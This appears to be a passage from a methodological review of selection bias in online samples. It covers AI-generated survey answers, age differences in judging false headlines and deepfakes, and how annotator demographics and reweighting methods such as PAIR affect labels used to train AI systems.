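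The most direct evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), which linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to their Prolific records. AI help was rare and a few people accounted for much of it, but researchers routinely approved submissions that used it. The histories covered only ChatGPT, and people willing to donate them may be more honest than most.

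Zhang and colleagues compared platforms rather than age groups, but their data show how AI answers can create a difference between samples. They asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed responses that failed the checks, the averages were 1.22 and 0.85, a difference that could be due to chance.

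AI answers may raise scores on a test of judgement, whereas random clicking would lower them. In the Prolific-funded study, chatbots outperformed people on nearly all measures of answer quality. If 20% of younger respondents and 5% of older ones submitted AI answers that were 95% correct, two groups who truly score 75% would average 79% and 76%. Younger people would appear better at judgement by 3 points, whereas random guessing in the same proportions made them look worse by 3.75 points. A sample could contain both AI answers and random ones, and the errors might cancel out.

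When people use AI to answer opinion questions or write responses, the answers are more likely to hide differences between groups. Rilla and colleagues point out that chatbots' answers vary less than people's and reflect the dominant patterns in their training data. If a fifth of each group submitted the same AI answers, a 10-point gap in opinion would shrink to 8 points.

The amount someone can earn from surveys differs greatly between types of panel. In a hypothetical example from Pew's *Q&A*, someone with five automated accounts on opt-in sites, each taking 200 surveys a day for $1 apiece, could earn $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's own panel has one account, gets fewer than two surveys a month and would earn about $22 a month. According to *Public opinion trends in American society*, the problem of insincere answers is almost non-existent in face-to-face interviews.

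Opt-in companies have responded mainly by checking identities and tracking behaviour over time. YouGov now verifies identities and looks for duplicate accounts, and it reports that under 1% of its British panel members fail its tests. Rothschild and colleagues, two of whom have worked for or advised Prolific, argue that an automated account on such a platform would have to build a believable history as well as pass the checks in one survey. In the trials by Zhang and colleagues, an agent whose designer knew all the checks in advance escaped detection, but was slower than a person and cost about six times what the survey paid. They recommend that researchers keep changing their checks.

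Countermeasures can affect who takes part. Xu and Malkin found that measures such as asking people not to use AI and disabling copy and paste reduced AI use but did not necessarily improve the data. Rilla and colleagues note that some participants use a chatbot only to translate instructions or improve their wording, so a strict rule could exclude more people answering in a second language. A requirement to give spoken or filmed answers is harder to get around but raises privacy concerns. If those concerns are more common in one age group than another, the requirement could drive away sincere people, as voter-file matching did.

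## Age and the ability to spot false news and deepfakes

In online experiments where people judge whether news headlines are true, older participants tend to do better than younger ones. Outside the experiments, older people share more false news. *One Dose Is Not Enough* cites research in which people over 65 were seven times as likely as those aged 18 to 29 to share fake political stories. The review *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (2025) notes that nobody has fully explained this contradiction. Selection could partly explain it if the older people who take headline tests are better at them than most people their age.

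### How large the age difference is

In April 2023 YouGov tested 1,516 American adults from its opt-in panel. Each saw ten real headlines and ten fakes that University of Cambridge researchers had created with the help of AI. People aged 45 and over classified an average of 15 of the 20 correctly, and younger adults averaged 12. Some 37% of the younger adults got ten or fewer right, compared with 14% of the older ones.

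Bogus respondents who guess at random could account for some of this, since opt-in samples seem to contain more of them among respondents who say they are young adults. But a guesser averages 10 out of 20, so if sincere younger people scored 15, guessers would have to make up three fifths of the younger group to bring its average down to 12. If they made up one fifth, the average would fall only to 14.

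In *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024) pooled the individual answers from 31 American experiments, in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgements about headlines. Participants were right 68% of the time, and older participants were more accurate than younger ones.

Age is a weak predictor of how well a particular person will spot false information. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.125 between age and the ability to tell true political statements from false ones among 600 crowd workers, so age accounted for less than 2% of the variation. A literature review, *Belief in False Information* (2026), lists seven studies in which younger people believed more false information, one in which older people did, and three that found no effect. The review describes age as at most a weak indicator.

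"Older" also means different ages in research on judging news and research on sharing it. Sultan and colleagues' oldest group was aged 48 to 88, according to the Max Planck Society's *Educated but easily fooled?*, and YouGov's older group began at 45, whereas the sharing figure is for people over 65. People in their fifties could be good at judging headlines while some people in their seventies share a lot of false ones.

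### Discrimination ability and response bias

A person's score on a headline test depends partly on how well they tell true headlines from false ones (discrimination ability) and partly on their general tendency to answer "true" or "false" whatever the headline (response bias). Sultan and colleagues point out that most studies report only accuracy, which mixes the two.

Suppose a trusting group rates 70% of true headlines and 40% of false ones as true. For a sceptical group, both figures are 10 points lower, at 60% and 30%.

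| | Trusting group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines called true | 70% | 60% |
| False headlines called true | 40% | 30% |
| Accuracy if every headline is false | 60% | 70% |
| Accuracy if 80% are false | 62% | 68% |
| Accuracy if half are false | 65% | 65% |
| Accuracy if 20% are false | 68% | 62% |

A researcher who used only false headlines would conclude that the sceptical group was better by 10 points, but the trusting group would score higher if most of the headlines were true.

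Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, separates the two influences. It measures discrimination with d′, the score from the attention test described earlier:

d′ = z(share of true headlines called true) − z(share of false headlines called true)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is 0.52 and z(30%) is −0.52. For the trusting group, d′ is 0.52 + 0.25, or about 0.78. It is the same for the sceptical group, at 0.25 + 0.52. The average of the two *z* values measures response bias, and is +0.14 for the trusting group and −0.14 for the sceptical group.

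Using equal numbers of true and false headlines removes the problem in this example, but not in every case. If a third group had the same d′ but called only 10% of false headlines true, it would call about 31% of true headlines true. Its accuracy on a balanced test would be 60%, even though it can tell true headlines from false ones as well as the other two groups.

Sultan and colleagues measured discrimination ability separately from the tendency to answer "false", and found that age was related to both. Older participants had better discrimination ability (coefficient 0.38, 95% interval 0.29 to 0.47) and were more inclined to answer "false" (−0.19, 95% interval −0.24 to −0.14). Both differences helped them reject false headlines, but the inclination to answer "false" also made them more prone to reject true ones. An experiment with only false headlines would therefore have exaggerated their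 advantage. *Belief in False Information* lists seven studies as finding younger people more credulous, and one of these, by Halpern and colleagues, looked only at false news.

YouGov's averages also suggest that older people are better at telling real headlines from fake ones, but not more sceptical. Older adults got 8 of the 10 real headlines and 7 of the 10 fakes right, while younger adults got 6 of each. Treating each group's averages as one person's scores gives a d′ of about 1.4 for the older group and 0.5 for the younger. The older group called 11 of the 20 headlines real and the younger group 10, so older people were, if anything, slightly more trusting. The choice of headlines may have affected these results, since eight of the ten real ones came from the polling organisations Pew and Gallup.

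Other studies have found an age difference in either discrimination or response bias, but not both. *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* reports better discrimination among older people and no age difference in response bias. In *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure*, older people gave lower accuracy ratings to both real and fake headlines in both experiments, but they were not clearly better at telling real from fake. In the first experiment, younger adults rated real headlines 0.27 points higher than fakes they had seen once, and older adults rated them 0.36 points higher. In the second, the difference was 0.30 points for younger adults and 0.27 for older adults.

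### Selection as an explanation

People in headline experiments choose to take part, and where researchers recruit them affects how well they do. Sultan and colleagues report that participants recruited on MTurk were better at telling true headlines from false ones than those recruited on Lucid, though this doesn't show whether the age gap differs between the two platforms.

Older volunteers may be unusually able for their age, as in the cognitive tests described earlier, and may also be more used to the internet or more interested in politics. But a study of social media records would include older people who would never sign up for an experiment.

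The two findings can also both be true of the same population, because a headline test measures average skill, while a few people may share most of the false stories. Suppose that 2% of younger people and 10% of older people share false news, and that these sharers judge half of headlines correctly. Everyone else judges 70% correctly if young and 74% if old. Younger people then average 69.6% and older people 71.6%, so older people are better judges on average even though they are five times as likely to share false news. If none of the older sharers take part in the experiment, the older average rises to 74% and the age gap grows from 2 to 4.4 percentage points.

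Lyons, Montgomery and Reifler (2024), in *Partisanship and older Americans' engagement with dubious political news*, tested whether the contradiction arises only because the two kinds of research sample different people. They used three surveys that YouGov ran around the 2018 midterm elections, with nearly 10,000 American respondents in total. Respondents rated the accuracy of mainstream and false headlines from 1 to 4. The researchers also had records of the websites that 4,484 of the respondents visited on their computers and mobile devices just after the survey.

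The contradiction appeared here too. People over 60 were 5 percentage points more likely than people under 30 to visit at least one dubious news site, and dubious sites made up a larger share of the news sites they visited. But they were no worse at telling mainstream headlines from false ones. Lyons and colleagues measured this by subtracting each person's average rating of false headlines from their average rating of mainstream ones, and the two age groups differed by only 0.003 points (margin of error about 0.07). Over-60s rated both kinds of headline 0.16 points lower than under-30s, much like the sceptical group in the table above.

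Using different samples for judgement and behaviour therefore can't be the whole explanation. Selection could still affect both results. YouGov matched and weighted the respondents to resemble the American population, but they all came from an opt-in panel. If the panel's older members are unusually interested in politics, they may visit more news sites of every kind and recognise more headlines. In this sample, the link between age and visiting news sites weakened when Lyons and colleagues adjusted for political interest and knowledge.

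Those adjustments may also be one reason why they, unlike Sultan and colleagues, found no age advantage in judging headlines. Political knowledge increased with age among their respondents. If older people judge headlines well partly because they know more about politics, comparing them with equally knowledgeable younger people removes some of their advantage. Sultan and colleagues adjusted for education, party and analytical thinking, but not for political knowledge.

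The browsing records add another stage of selection. They covered 76% of respondents in the first survey, 63% in the second and 22% in the third. Coverage fell because few members who had agreed to tracking were left to survey for the first time, so the low figure doesn't mean that 78% refused. Still, people who let a company record their browsing may differ from those who don't, and the difference may vary with age. Comparing the headline ratings of tracked and untracked respondents within each age group would help check this.

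### Partisanship as an explanation

Lyons and colleagues argue that older Americans visit dubious sites mainly because they are more partisan. When people rated their warmth towards each party on 100-point scales, the gap between their own party and the other was about 11 points wider among over-60s than under-30s. Party loyalty also affected older people's judgement of headlines more. Under-30s rated mainstream headlines 0.36 points more accurate when the story favoured their own party, while over-60s rated them 0.64 points more accurate. For false headlines, the differences were 0.48 points for under-30s and 0.63 for over-60s.

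The surveys also included "hyperpartisan" headlines, which were heavily slanted but had not been found false by fact-checkers. Over-60s were worse than under-30s at telling these from mainstream headlines, by about 0.17 points. Many sites that researchers classify as dubious publish this kind of story, so someone could visit these sites often and still do well on a test that contrasts mainstream news with outright falsehoods.

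Ramos and Van Boven (2026), in *The age of misinformation*, found a similar pattern around the 2022 elections in Brazil (697 people) and the United States (1,716 people). Age did not reliably predict how well people told true information from false, but older people showed more partisan bias both in judging political news and in deciding what to share. The differences remained after adjusting for income and education, and measures of thinking style did not explain them. Both studies were exploratory, meaning they weren't designed to test a prediction fixed in advance.

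Selection for general skill can explain a high test score more easily than it can explain partisan bias. Each participant rates some headlines that favour their party and some that don't, so unusual scepticism, for example, lowers both ratings. Older people who are merely good with computers have no obvious reason to show more partisan bias, but a panel that often asks about politics may attract unusually partisan older people, who would show more. If the panel attracts strong partisans more among older people than among younger ones, it will exaggerate the age difference in partisanship.

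A researcher could separate the two explanations by giving the same headlines to a probability sample and comparing the age difference in partisan bias with that in an opt-in panel. If the difference were much smaller in the probability sample, selection would be the more likely cause. Neither study can separate the effects of ageing from those of belonging to a particular generation. Lyons and colleagues also measured visits to websites but not whether people shared the stories.

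In Lyons's third survey, a random half of respondents saw ten tips for spotting false news. The tips improved people's ability to tell mainstream from false headlines by 0.13 points on average. Over-60s benefited by only 0.006 points more than under-30s, which suggests that they had no special need of the training, although many people blame older adults' sharing of false news on a lack of digital skills. The surveys did not measure digital literacy, but Lyons said in a lecture that it falls with age, while news literacy, an understanding of how news is produced, rises (reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Why are older adults more likely to share misinformation online?*).

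That result is uncertain because the margin of error around the 0.006 was about 0.15 points, larger than the average benefit. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults* found that an online course improved older people's judgements of both true and false news. The comparison group also consisted of older people, so the study shows that they can learn these skills but not whether they are worse at them than younger people.

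### Paid recruits and website visitors judge the same deepfakes

Deepfakes are images or videos that AI has generated or altered, often by replacing one person's face with another's. Spotting them depends less on political knowledge than judging headlines does. *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 15,016 participants. In the first, 5,524 people who had found the researchers' website picked the deepfake from pairs of videos. The second used single videos and included both website visitors and paid recruits from Prolific, so it shows how much the recruitment method can matter when the task is the same.

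| | Paid recruits | Website visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 304 | 9,188 |
| Videos seen by a typical participant | 20 | about 7 |
| Judgements correct | 66% | 69% |
| Average score on deepfakes | 57% | 63% |
| Average score on real videos | 72% | 70% |
| Effect of turning the video upside down | −4.3 points | −5.3 points |
| Effect of splitting the face horizontally | −6.1 points | −7.0 points |
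| Effect of covering the eyes | −4.4 points | −4.0 points |

The percentages of correct judgements are based on people who passed an attention check. The other scores and the effects are regression estimates. The estimated overall difference between visitors and recruits is 2.4 points, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points.

Visitors to the Detect Fakes website did better than paid recruits on deepfakes and slightly worse on real videos, so part of the difference was probably response bias. Everyone had been told that half the videos were fake, but people who seek out a site with that name may be more suspicious than people who pick a paid task from a list. The difference remained even though recruits earned $7.28 an hour and the top tenth received a 20% bonus.

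Visitors could also leave whenever they liked. Those who watched at least ten videos were right 72% of the time, compared with 69% for all visitors. Groh and colleagues found no evidence that accuracy changed as people watched more videos, so it seems more likely that people who were good at the task stayed longer than that they improved with practice. Researchers commonly exclude people who have judged only a few items to get more reliable scores, but a ten-video minimum here would have selected better judges.

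Groh and colleagues assigned the video alterations at random, and these had similar effects in the two samples even though the average scores differed. The age gap could still have differed between the samples, for example if the website had attracted skilled younger people but fairly typical older ones.

Nobody can check this, because the researchers did not collect visitors' demographics. A similar study could check it by asking all participants their age and comparing how much accuracy differs by age among visitors and among recruits. The accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest, because deepfakes have become more realistic since the study. The second experiment ran from late 2020 to January 2021 and used videos made for a competition that ended in 2020.

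### Deepfake detection by demographic group

For *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), Lovato, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues collected demographic data from 2,016 people, whom they recruited through Qualtrics panels to match the population of American social media users. Participants thought the study was about how people communicate. They watched two short videos and answered questions about the speakers before they learned about deepfakes and judged whether each speaker was real.

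Lovato and colleagues' participants were right 51% of the time, hardly better than chance. They called about 72% of the deepfakes real, and nearly the same share of the genuine videos. Lovato and colleagues compare this accuracy with the 66% that Groh and colleagues' paid recruits achieved and suggest that people do worse when they aren't looking for fakes. That is plausible, but the studies also used different participants, videos and questions, and Lovato and colleagues' participants had to judge from memory. We therefore can't tell how much each factor contributed to the 15-point difference.

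Younger people did better in this study, the reverse of the usual result for headlines. Participants aged 18 to 29 were more accurate than older participants on videos of people they took to be young. They were also more accurate than those aged 30 to 49 on videos of people who seemed to be 30 to 49. Men were more accurate than women on videos of men, and participants of colour were more accurate than white participants overall.

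These findings depend on small differences between subgroups. Each participant judged only two videos, so splitting the data by the participant's age and the speaker's age leaves few judgements in each combination. If two age groups each made 200 judgements of one type of video, the difference between their accuracy rates would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 3 points would take more than 2,000 judgements from each group.

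The number of comparisons is also a problem. Lovato and colleagues compared participants by gender, race and age, separately for several types of speaker. They drew 10,000 random resamples of their data and counted a difference as strong evidence if the same group did better in at least 95% of them. When two groups don't really differ, one or the other will reach that threshold by chance about one time in ten, so twelve such comparisons would produce about one false finding on average.

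The October 2022 version of the paper stated that accuracy increased with frequent social media use and with knowledge of deepfakes. The later version calls the evidence for both weak, because the differences appeared in only 83% and 94% of the resamples.

Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, dealt with multiple comparisons more strictly. They recruited 200 people through Prolific, each of whom judged 60 videos. Average accuracy was 74% for the half who saw videos from an established collection and 78% for the half who saw new recordings of everyday activities at home. They then tested whether eight characteristics, including age, gender and education, predicted a person's accuracy.

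They used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results reported as significant. It ranks the eight p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 8, the next with 2 × 0.05 ÷ 8, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The largest p-value that falls within its limit counts as significant, along with all the smaller ones. A p-value of 0.03 would be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold but not after this correction if the other seven were larger than 0.05.

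Only one of the 16 results was statistically significant. More educated people were less accurate on the home recordings, but not on the established collection, and Postiglione and colleagues suggest this may be a chance finding. Neither age nor gender predicted accuracy on either set.

With only 100 people per set, though, the study could have missed a real age difference. Each additional standard deviation of age went with about 2 points more accuracy on the established collection and 2.5 points less on the home recordings. The margin of error on each estimate is roughly 2.5 points, so people two standard deviations apart in age could differ by several points without the study detecting it. The correction against false findings also makes real differences harder to detect in small samples.

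Some deepfake studies cover such a narrow age range that their data show almost nothing about age, whatever the analysis. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) recruited through social media posters and word of mouth, and 171 of its 195 participants were between 21 and 30. The other 24 were in their thirties and made only 96 judgements in total. Even if those judgements were all independent, a comparison of the two age groups would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points and include no one over 40.

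Larger studies can lose participants unevenly across age groups. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), a study of deepfake faces on Prolific, excluded people who failed attention checks, left answers blank or finished in under six minutes. Of the 524 who remained, 342 came back for a second test five months later. Either the exclusions or the dropout could have changed the age gap. Because young people tend to work faster, a minimum time may exclude more of them, including some who answered accurately.

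## Demographic differences among people who label text for AI systems

A company that wants software to hide offensive comments usually starts by paying people to rate a sample of comments. These annotators might score each one from 1 ("not offensive at all") to 5 ("very offensive"), and a model then learns to predict scores for comments that nobody has rated. Other projects collect ratings of how polite an email is, how positive a speaker sounds, or whether it would be unfair to delete one comment and leave a similar one up. Developers also use these ratings to test finished models.

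*Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) separates objective tasks, where the aim is to find the true label, from subjective ones, where disagreement between annotators is itself worth measuring. Judging whether a headline is true is an objective task, while judging whether a comment is offensive is subjective because no outside fact settles the answer. If older annotators find comments more offensive than younger ones do, neither group is necessarily wrong.

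Selection bias in labels can be defined exactly once the researcher names a target population, the people whose judgement the labels should represent. The bias is the annotators' average rating minus the average that everyone in the target population would give. If a comment averages 2.5 among the annotators but would average 3.1 among all American adults, the label is 0.6 points too low for American adults. The same label is unbiased for a gaming forum if all its users would also give the comment an average of 2.5.

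### Differences of opinion and differences of accuracy

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, measured demographic differences among annotators. Their dataset, POPQUORN, contains 45,000 annotations from 1,484 Americans. They recruited a separate Prolific sample for each of four tasks, matched to the US population on sex, age and race. For these tasks, 262 people each rated the offensiveness of 50 Reddit comments, 506 each rated the politeness of 50 work emails, 459 each answered ten reading questions by highlighting words in a passage, and 257 rewrote emails to make them more polite.

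The table shows differences between groups judging the same texts, after adjustment for the other characteristics.

| Groups compared | Offensiveness (1–5) | Politeness (1–5) | Reading score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | −0.02 | −0.04 | −3.1 |
| Black minus white | +0.29 | +0.13 | −3.0 |
| Hispanic minus white | −0.30 | 0.00 | −8.7 |
| Over 65 minus under 25 | +0.12 | +0.21 | +0.8 |
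| Graduate degree minus high school | +0.05 | −0.14 | +6.0 |

Differences in the reading scores are differences in accuracy, because each answer is compared with a key. A developer with a key can throw out a wrong answer, whoever gave it. Ratings of offensiveness have no key, so the label depends on which annotators are chosen. But when Pei and Jurgens checked 50 cases that did not fully match the reading key, they found eight where the workers were right and the key was wrong.

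Screening annotators is also riskier without an answer key. In a pilot of the offensiveness task, Pei and Jurgens removed one of eight annotators for a low score on a tool that estimates competence from agreement with others. Someone who rarely agrees with others on a reading test is probably careless, but on an offensiveness task they may sincerely hold an unusual view. If such views are more common in one group, the screening creates differential selection.

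### Thousands of ratings from a few hundred people

Most of the demographic differences in POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings are less certain than they first appeared. Pei and Jurgens' regression allowed for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some people being stricter than others. It therefore treated 50 ratings from one strict person almost like ratings from 50 people.

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) repeated the analysis with a separate baseline for each annotator. The estimated differences barely changed, but their standard errors became about 3.5 times larger, and none of the differences remained statistically significant. In the original analysis, Black participants rated comments 0.18 points higher than Asian participants, with a standard error of 0.045. In the reanalysis, the difference was 0.19, with a standard error of 0.16 and a margin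 of error of about 0.31.

The size of this correction shows how much annotators differ. When each person gives *m* ratings and a share ρ of the variation comes from stable differences between people, standard errors grow by a factor of

√(1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

With 50 ratings per annotator and a factor of 3.56, ρ is about 0.24, which means that about a quarter of the variation left after accounting for the comments and demographics came from some annotators being consistently stricter than others. The standard errors imply that annotators' average ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.57 points.

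A study would need about 60 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.29 points, the estimated gap between Black and white participants. Giving each person 100 comments instead of 50 would barely help. According to *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025), only 65 of the 262 offensiveness annotators belonged to any racial or ethnic minority. The sample was too small for the reanalysis to show whether Black and white Americans differ in what they find offensive.

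The politeness results may hold up better, since almost twice as many people took part. If their standard errors also grew 3.5 times, the lower ratings from people with degrees would still be significant, but the difference between Black and Asian participants would not. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports that gender had no significant effect on labels of sexist tweets after a similar correction, which allowed for variation between annotators and between tweets.

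Small groups can also appear to hold different opinions because their averages are noisy. The comments in POPQUORN had offensiveness scores from an earlier project. White participants' average ratings correlated with those scores at 0.66, while the correlations for Black and Asian participants were about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens took this as a sign that most of the original annotators were white. But a typical comment had six or seven ratings from white participants and only about two from everyone else, so noise could explain part of the gap.

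The reliability of an average of *k* ratings is roughly *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the agreement between single ratings. Here *r* is 0.29, so the reliability is 0.73 for 6.5 ratings and 0.29 for one. Correlations shrink with the square root of reliability. If a group had the same opinions as white participants but gave only one rating per comment, its ratings would correlate with the old scores at about 0.66 × √(0.29 ÷ 0.73), or 0.42, so group size alone could explain most of the difference.

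### How much of the variation demographics explain

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) compares several datasets in which people rated the safety of content. Adding demographics to the analysis reduced the variation between raters by 5.25% on average and improved the fit in all but two of the datasets. Variation between raters is only part of the variation in ratings, so demographics explain a smaller share of the whole. In a dataset like POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, where stable differences between people make up about a quarter of the remaining variation, demographics would account for a little over 1% of that remaining variation.

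Such a small share is compatible with a sizeable gap between groups. If the whole 5.25% came from a difference between two equally large groups, their averages would be about 0.47 standard deviations apart. A random member of the stricter group would be stricter than a random member of the other group 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were alike. A researcher could correctly report this difference, but a developer who used group membership to guess one person's ratings would often be wrong. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a review of research on annotator disagreement, warns against that kind of guess.

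Demographics do not seem to identify unreliable annotators. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found in two datasets that neither demographics nor psychological traits usefully predicted how inconsistent a person's answers were.

When a task has correct answers, annotators may differ much less. In *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026), annotators gave scores for correctness. Differences between annotators made up about 1% of the variation, while differences between questions made up about a third.

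### Why studies reach different conclusions

A larger sample can detect smaller differences. For *Impact of Annotator Demographics on Sentiment Dataset Labeling*, Ding, You and colleagues (2022) recruited over 1,000 people through Prolific and kept 886. These annotators rated how positive speakers sounded in 500 video clips, each also shown as text, sound or silent video, on a scale from −3 to +3. Ratings rose with age by 0.0045 points a year (standard error 0.0013), or 0.18 points over 40 years, in an analysis that allowed for differences between annotators. Women's ratings differed from other people's by only 0.07 points.

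Recruitment could have influenced those results. Ding and colleagues collected their data in the summer of 2021, when the TikTok video brought many young women to Prolific. They recruited their first 500 participants without demographic restrictions, and in that group women gave 79% of the labels and people under 30 gave 85%. They then recruited another 500 from underrepresented groups, which improved the balance but could not show whether the young women resembled other women their age.

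Ding and colleagues also tested how much the mix of annotators could change a model's measured accuracy. They scored three existing sentiment models against the new labels, varying the weights given to 16 groups of annotators defined by age and gender. One model's accuracy fell from 77.8% with the most favourable weights to 72.9% with the least favourable. With weights based on the US census, its accuracy was 77.0%, and the other two models were also within about a point of their most favourable scores. The extreme result may partly reflect noise, because each version of a clip had only about 13 ratings, fewer than one per group.

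For *Whose Preferences?* (2024), Agis Lerner, Ash and colleagues recruited 500 people from MTurk and 500 from Prolific to judge pairs of similar comments about different social groups. Disagreement was about equally common on both platforms, which suggests that the choice of platform mattered little here. Both samples could, however, differ from the public in the same way.

Even recruiting again from the same source can change the findings. Maurer and colleagues randomly split the 4,309 annotators of D3CODE, a collection of toxicity ratings from several countries, into halves with similar demographics. Both halves rated the same texts under the same instructions, but only about half of the effects appeared in both. The only personal characteristic with an effect by itself in both halves was a moral value, how much people cared about protecting others from harm.

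A difference between groups can reverse depending on which question they are asked. Agis Lerner and colleagues asked people whether it would be acceptable to treat two comments differently, and what the average American would say. People aged 38 and over had 0.85 times the odds of younger people of finding different treatment acceptable, but 1.27 times the odds of expecting the average American to find it acceptable. If 30% of younger people found it acceptable, an odds ratio of 0.85 would mean about 27% of older people did. Beck found that hate-speech labels depended on both the annotator's first language and whether the questions appeared on one screen or two.

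Researchers also choose the texts, often those most likely to divide people. Agis Lerner and colleagues used the 1,500 pairs with the most disagreement from an earlier collection of 6,902. Pei and Jurgens deliberately included many borderline comments. Demographic differences measured on such texts may be larger than on ordinary comments. In Maurer and colleagues' analysis of POPQUORN, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger ones', so the age gap would depend on how many comments contained such words.

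An age gap can also depend on the annotators' politics. In a dataset of hate-speech ratings, Maurer and colleagues found no overall effect of age, but older annotators gave lower ratings than younger ones among conservatives and higher ratings among liberals. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found mostly weak links between demographics and labels for election posts. The strongest was between political ideology and labelling a post as speculation, at 0.27 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1.

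Suppose older liberals rate comments 0.3 points higher than younger liberals, and the difference is reversed among everyone else. If liberals make up half of both age groups, the differences cancel out. If they make up 70% of both, older people rate comments 0.12 points higher on average, and if they make up 30%, 0.12 points lower. Studies on two platforms with the same age distribution could therefore find opposite age gaps. Adjusting for politics, like adjusting for education in the cognitive tests, would answer a different question, which is how ratings differ by age among people with the same politics.

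Groups may also see different texts. In the same hate-speech data, comments with many slang words or misspellings went to more Hindu annotators, who tended to rate them as not hateful. Maurer and colleagues treat this as an accident of who received which comments. Assigning texts at random within each group would prevent such imbalances on average.

Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, tested whether people with direct experience of a topic label it differently. Half of the 104 people they recruited had relevant experience, such as migration in the case of posts about immigration. The two halves did not differ significantly in how harmful they rated the posts (p = 0.61), though with only 52 people in each, the study could have missed a moderate difference. In one version of the task, a chatbot first interviewed annotators about their own lives. Those annotators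 gave higher harm ratings, averaging 3.12 out of 5 compared with 2.78 without the interview. The interview may have reminded people of relevant experiences or led them to guess which answers the researchers wanted.

### Copying labels from underrepresented groups

Developers who know their annotators' demographics can try to correct for an unbalanced group before training a model. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues adapt post-stratification for this purpose. Their method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication, copies labels from underrepresented groups until each group's share of the labels matches its share of the population.

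Suppose ten annotators label a post. Eight are under 40 and two are 40 or over, but the target population is split evenly between the two age groups.

1. Divide each group's population share by its share of the annotators. The weights are 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 for younger annotators and 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 for older ones.
2. Multiply both weights by the same number, here 1.6, to get whole numbers. The weights become 1 and 4.
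3. Keep one copy of each younger annotator's label and four of each older annotator's. There are now 16 labels, eight from each group.
4. Train the model on all 16.

Suppose two of the eight younger annotators and one of the two older ones call the post offensive. Counting each older annotator's label four times raises the share of "offensive" labels from 3 in 10 (30%) to 6 in 16 (37.5%), halfway between the groups' averages of 25% and 50%. The repeated labels add no new information, and because two people now supply half the labels, the ten original labels are only about as informative as 6.4 equally weighted ones (16² ÷ 40).

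Weights don't always convert to whole numbers of copies. With seven younger annotators and three older ones, balancing the two groups would take 2.33 copies of each older annotator's label for every copy of a younger annotator's. Rounding to two would give older people 46% of the labels. Using seven copies of each older annotator's label and three of each younger annotator's would give each group exactly half, but would make the training set larger.

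Eckman and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on 3,000 real tweets, each with 12 labels. The simulated population had equal numbers of two types of people, A and B. If 40% of the real annotators had called a tweet offensive, for example, type A might have a 30% chance of doing so and type B a 50% chance. The researchers varied this shift from 5 to 30 percentage points in each direction and created four sets of labels.

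| Set of labels | Type A labels per tweet | Type B labels per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, 9 labels | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, 12 labels | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted by PAIR | 6 | 3, plus a copy of each |

For each set, they trained RoBERTa, a language model, on 2,000 tweets and tested it on 500, averaging the results of five runs. With unbalanced labels, the model's average predicted probability of offensiveness was too low, and the error grew with the difference between the types. Given the proportions of each type, a 30-point shift makes the labels too low by 10 points in the nine-label set and 15 in the other, except where a probability reaches 0 or 100%. After PAIR, the error stayed about as small as with representative labels.

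Only the average prediction improved. Accuracy in classifying tweets hardly differed between the four sets. Eckman and colleagues later corrected their description of the error measure, in which a prediction that is too high for one tweet can cancel one that is too low for another. When they calculated the error tweet by tweet, it followed the same pattern as accuracy. For hate speech, which was rare in the data, PAIR produced no clear improvement except on tweets where the original annotators were almost evenly divided.

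### When recruits differ from the rest of their group

PAIR assumes that a group's recruited members label texts much like the rest of the group. The simulation guaranteed this, because a person's type determined the probability of every label and the type B annotators were typical of type B. In real data, people who join a platform may not be typical of their group, as the earlier cases show.

In the ten-annotator example, the two older recruits averaged 50%. The table shows what happens if the older population as a whole would average something different, while the younger recruits' average of 25% is still typical of their group.

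| All older people who would call the post offensive | True share in the population | Ten original labels | After PAIR | True age gap | Measured age gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.5% | 30% | 37.5% | +25 points | +25 points |
| 70% | 47.5% | 30% | 37.5% | +45 points | +25 points |
| 10% | 17.5% | 30% | 37.5% | −15 points | +25 points |

PAIR reduces the error in the overall share from 17.5 points to 10 in the second row, but increases it from 12.5 points to 20 in the third. After copying, the overall error equals the older group's population share times the error among its recruits, which is 0.5 × 40 = 20 points in the last row. Like any weighting by age alone, PAIR does not change the measured age gap.

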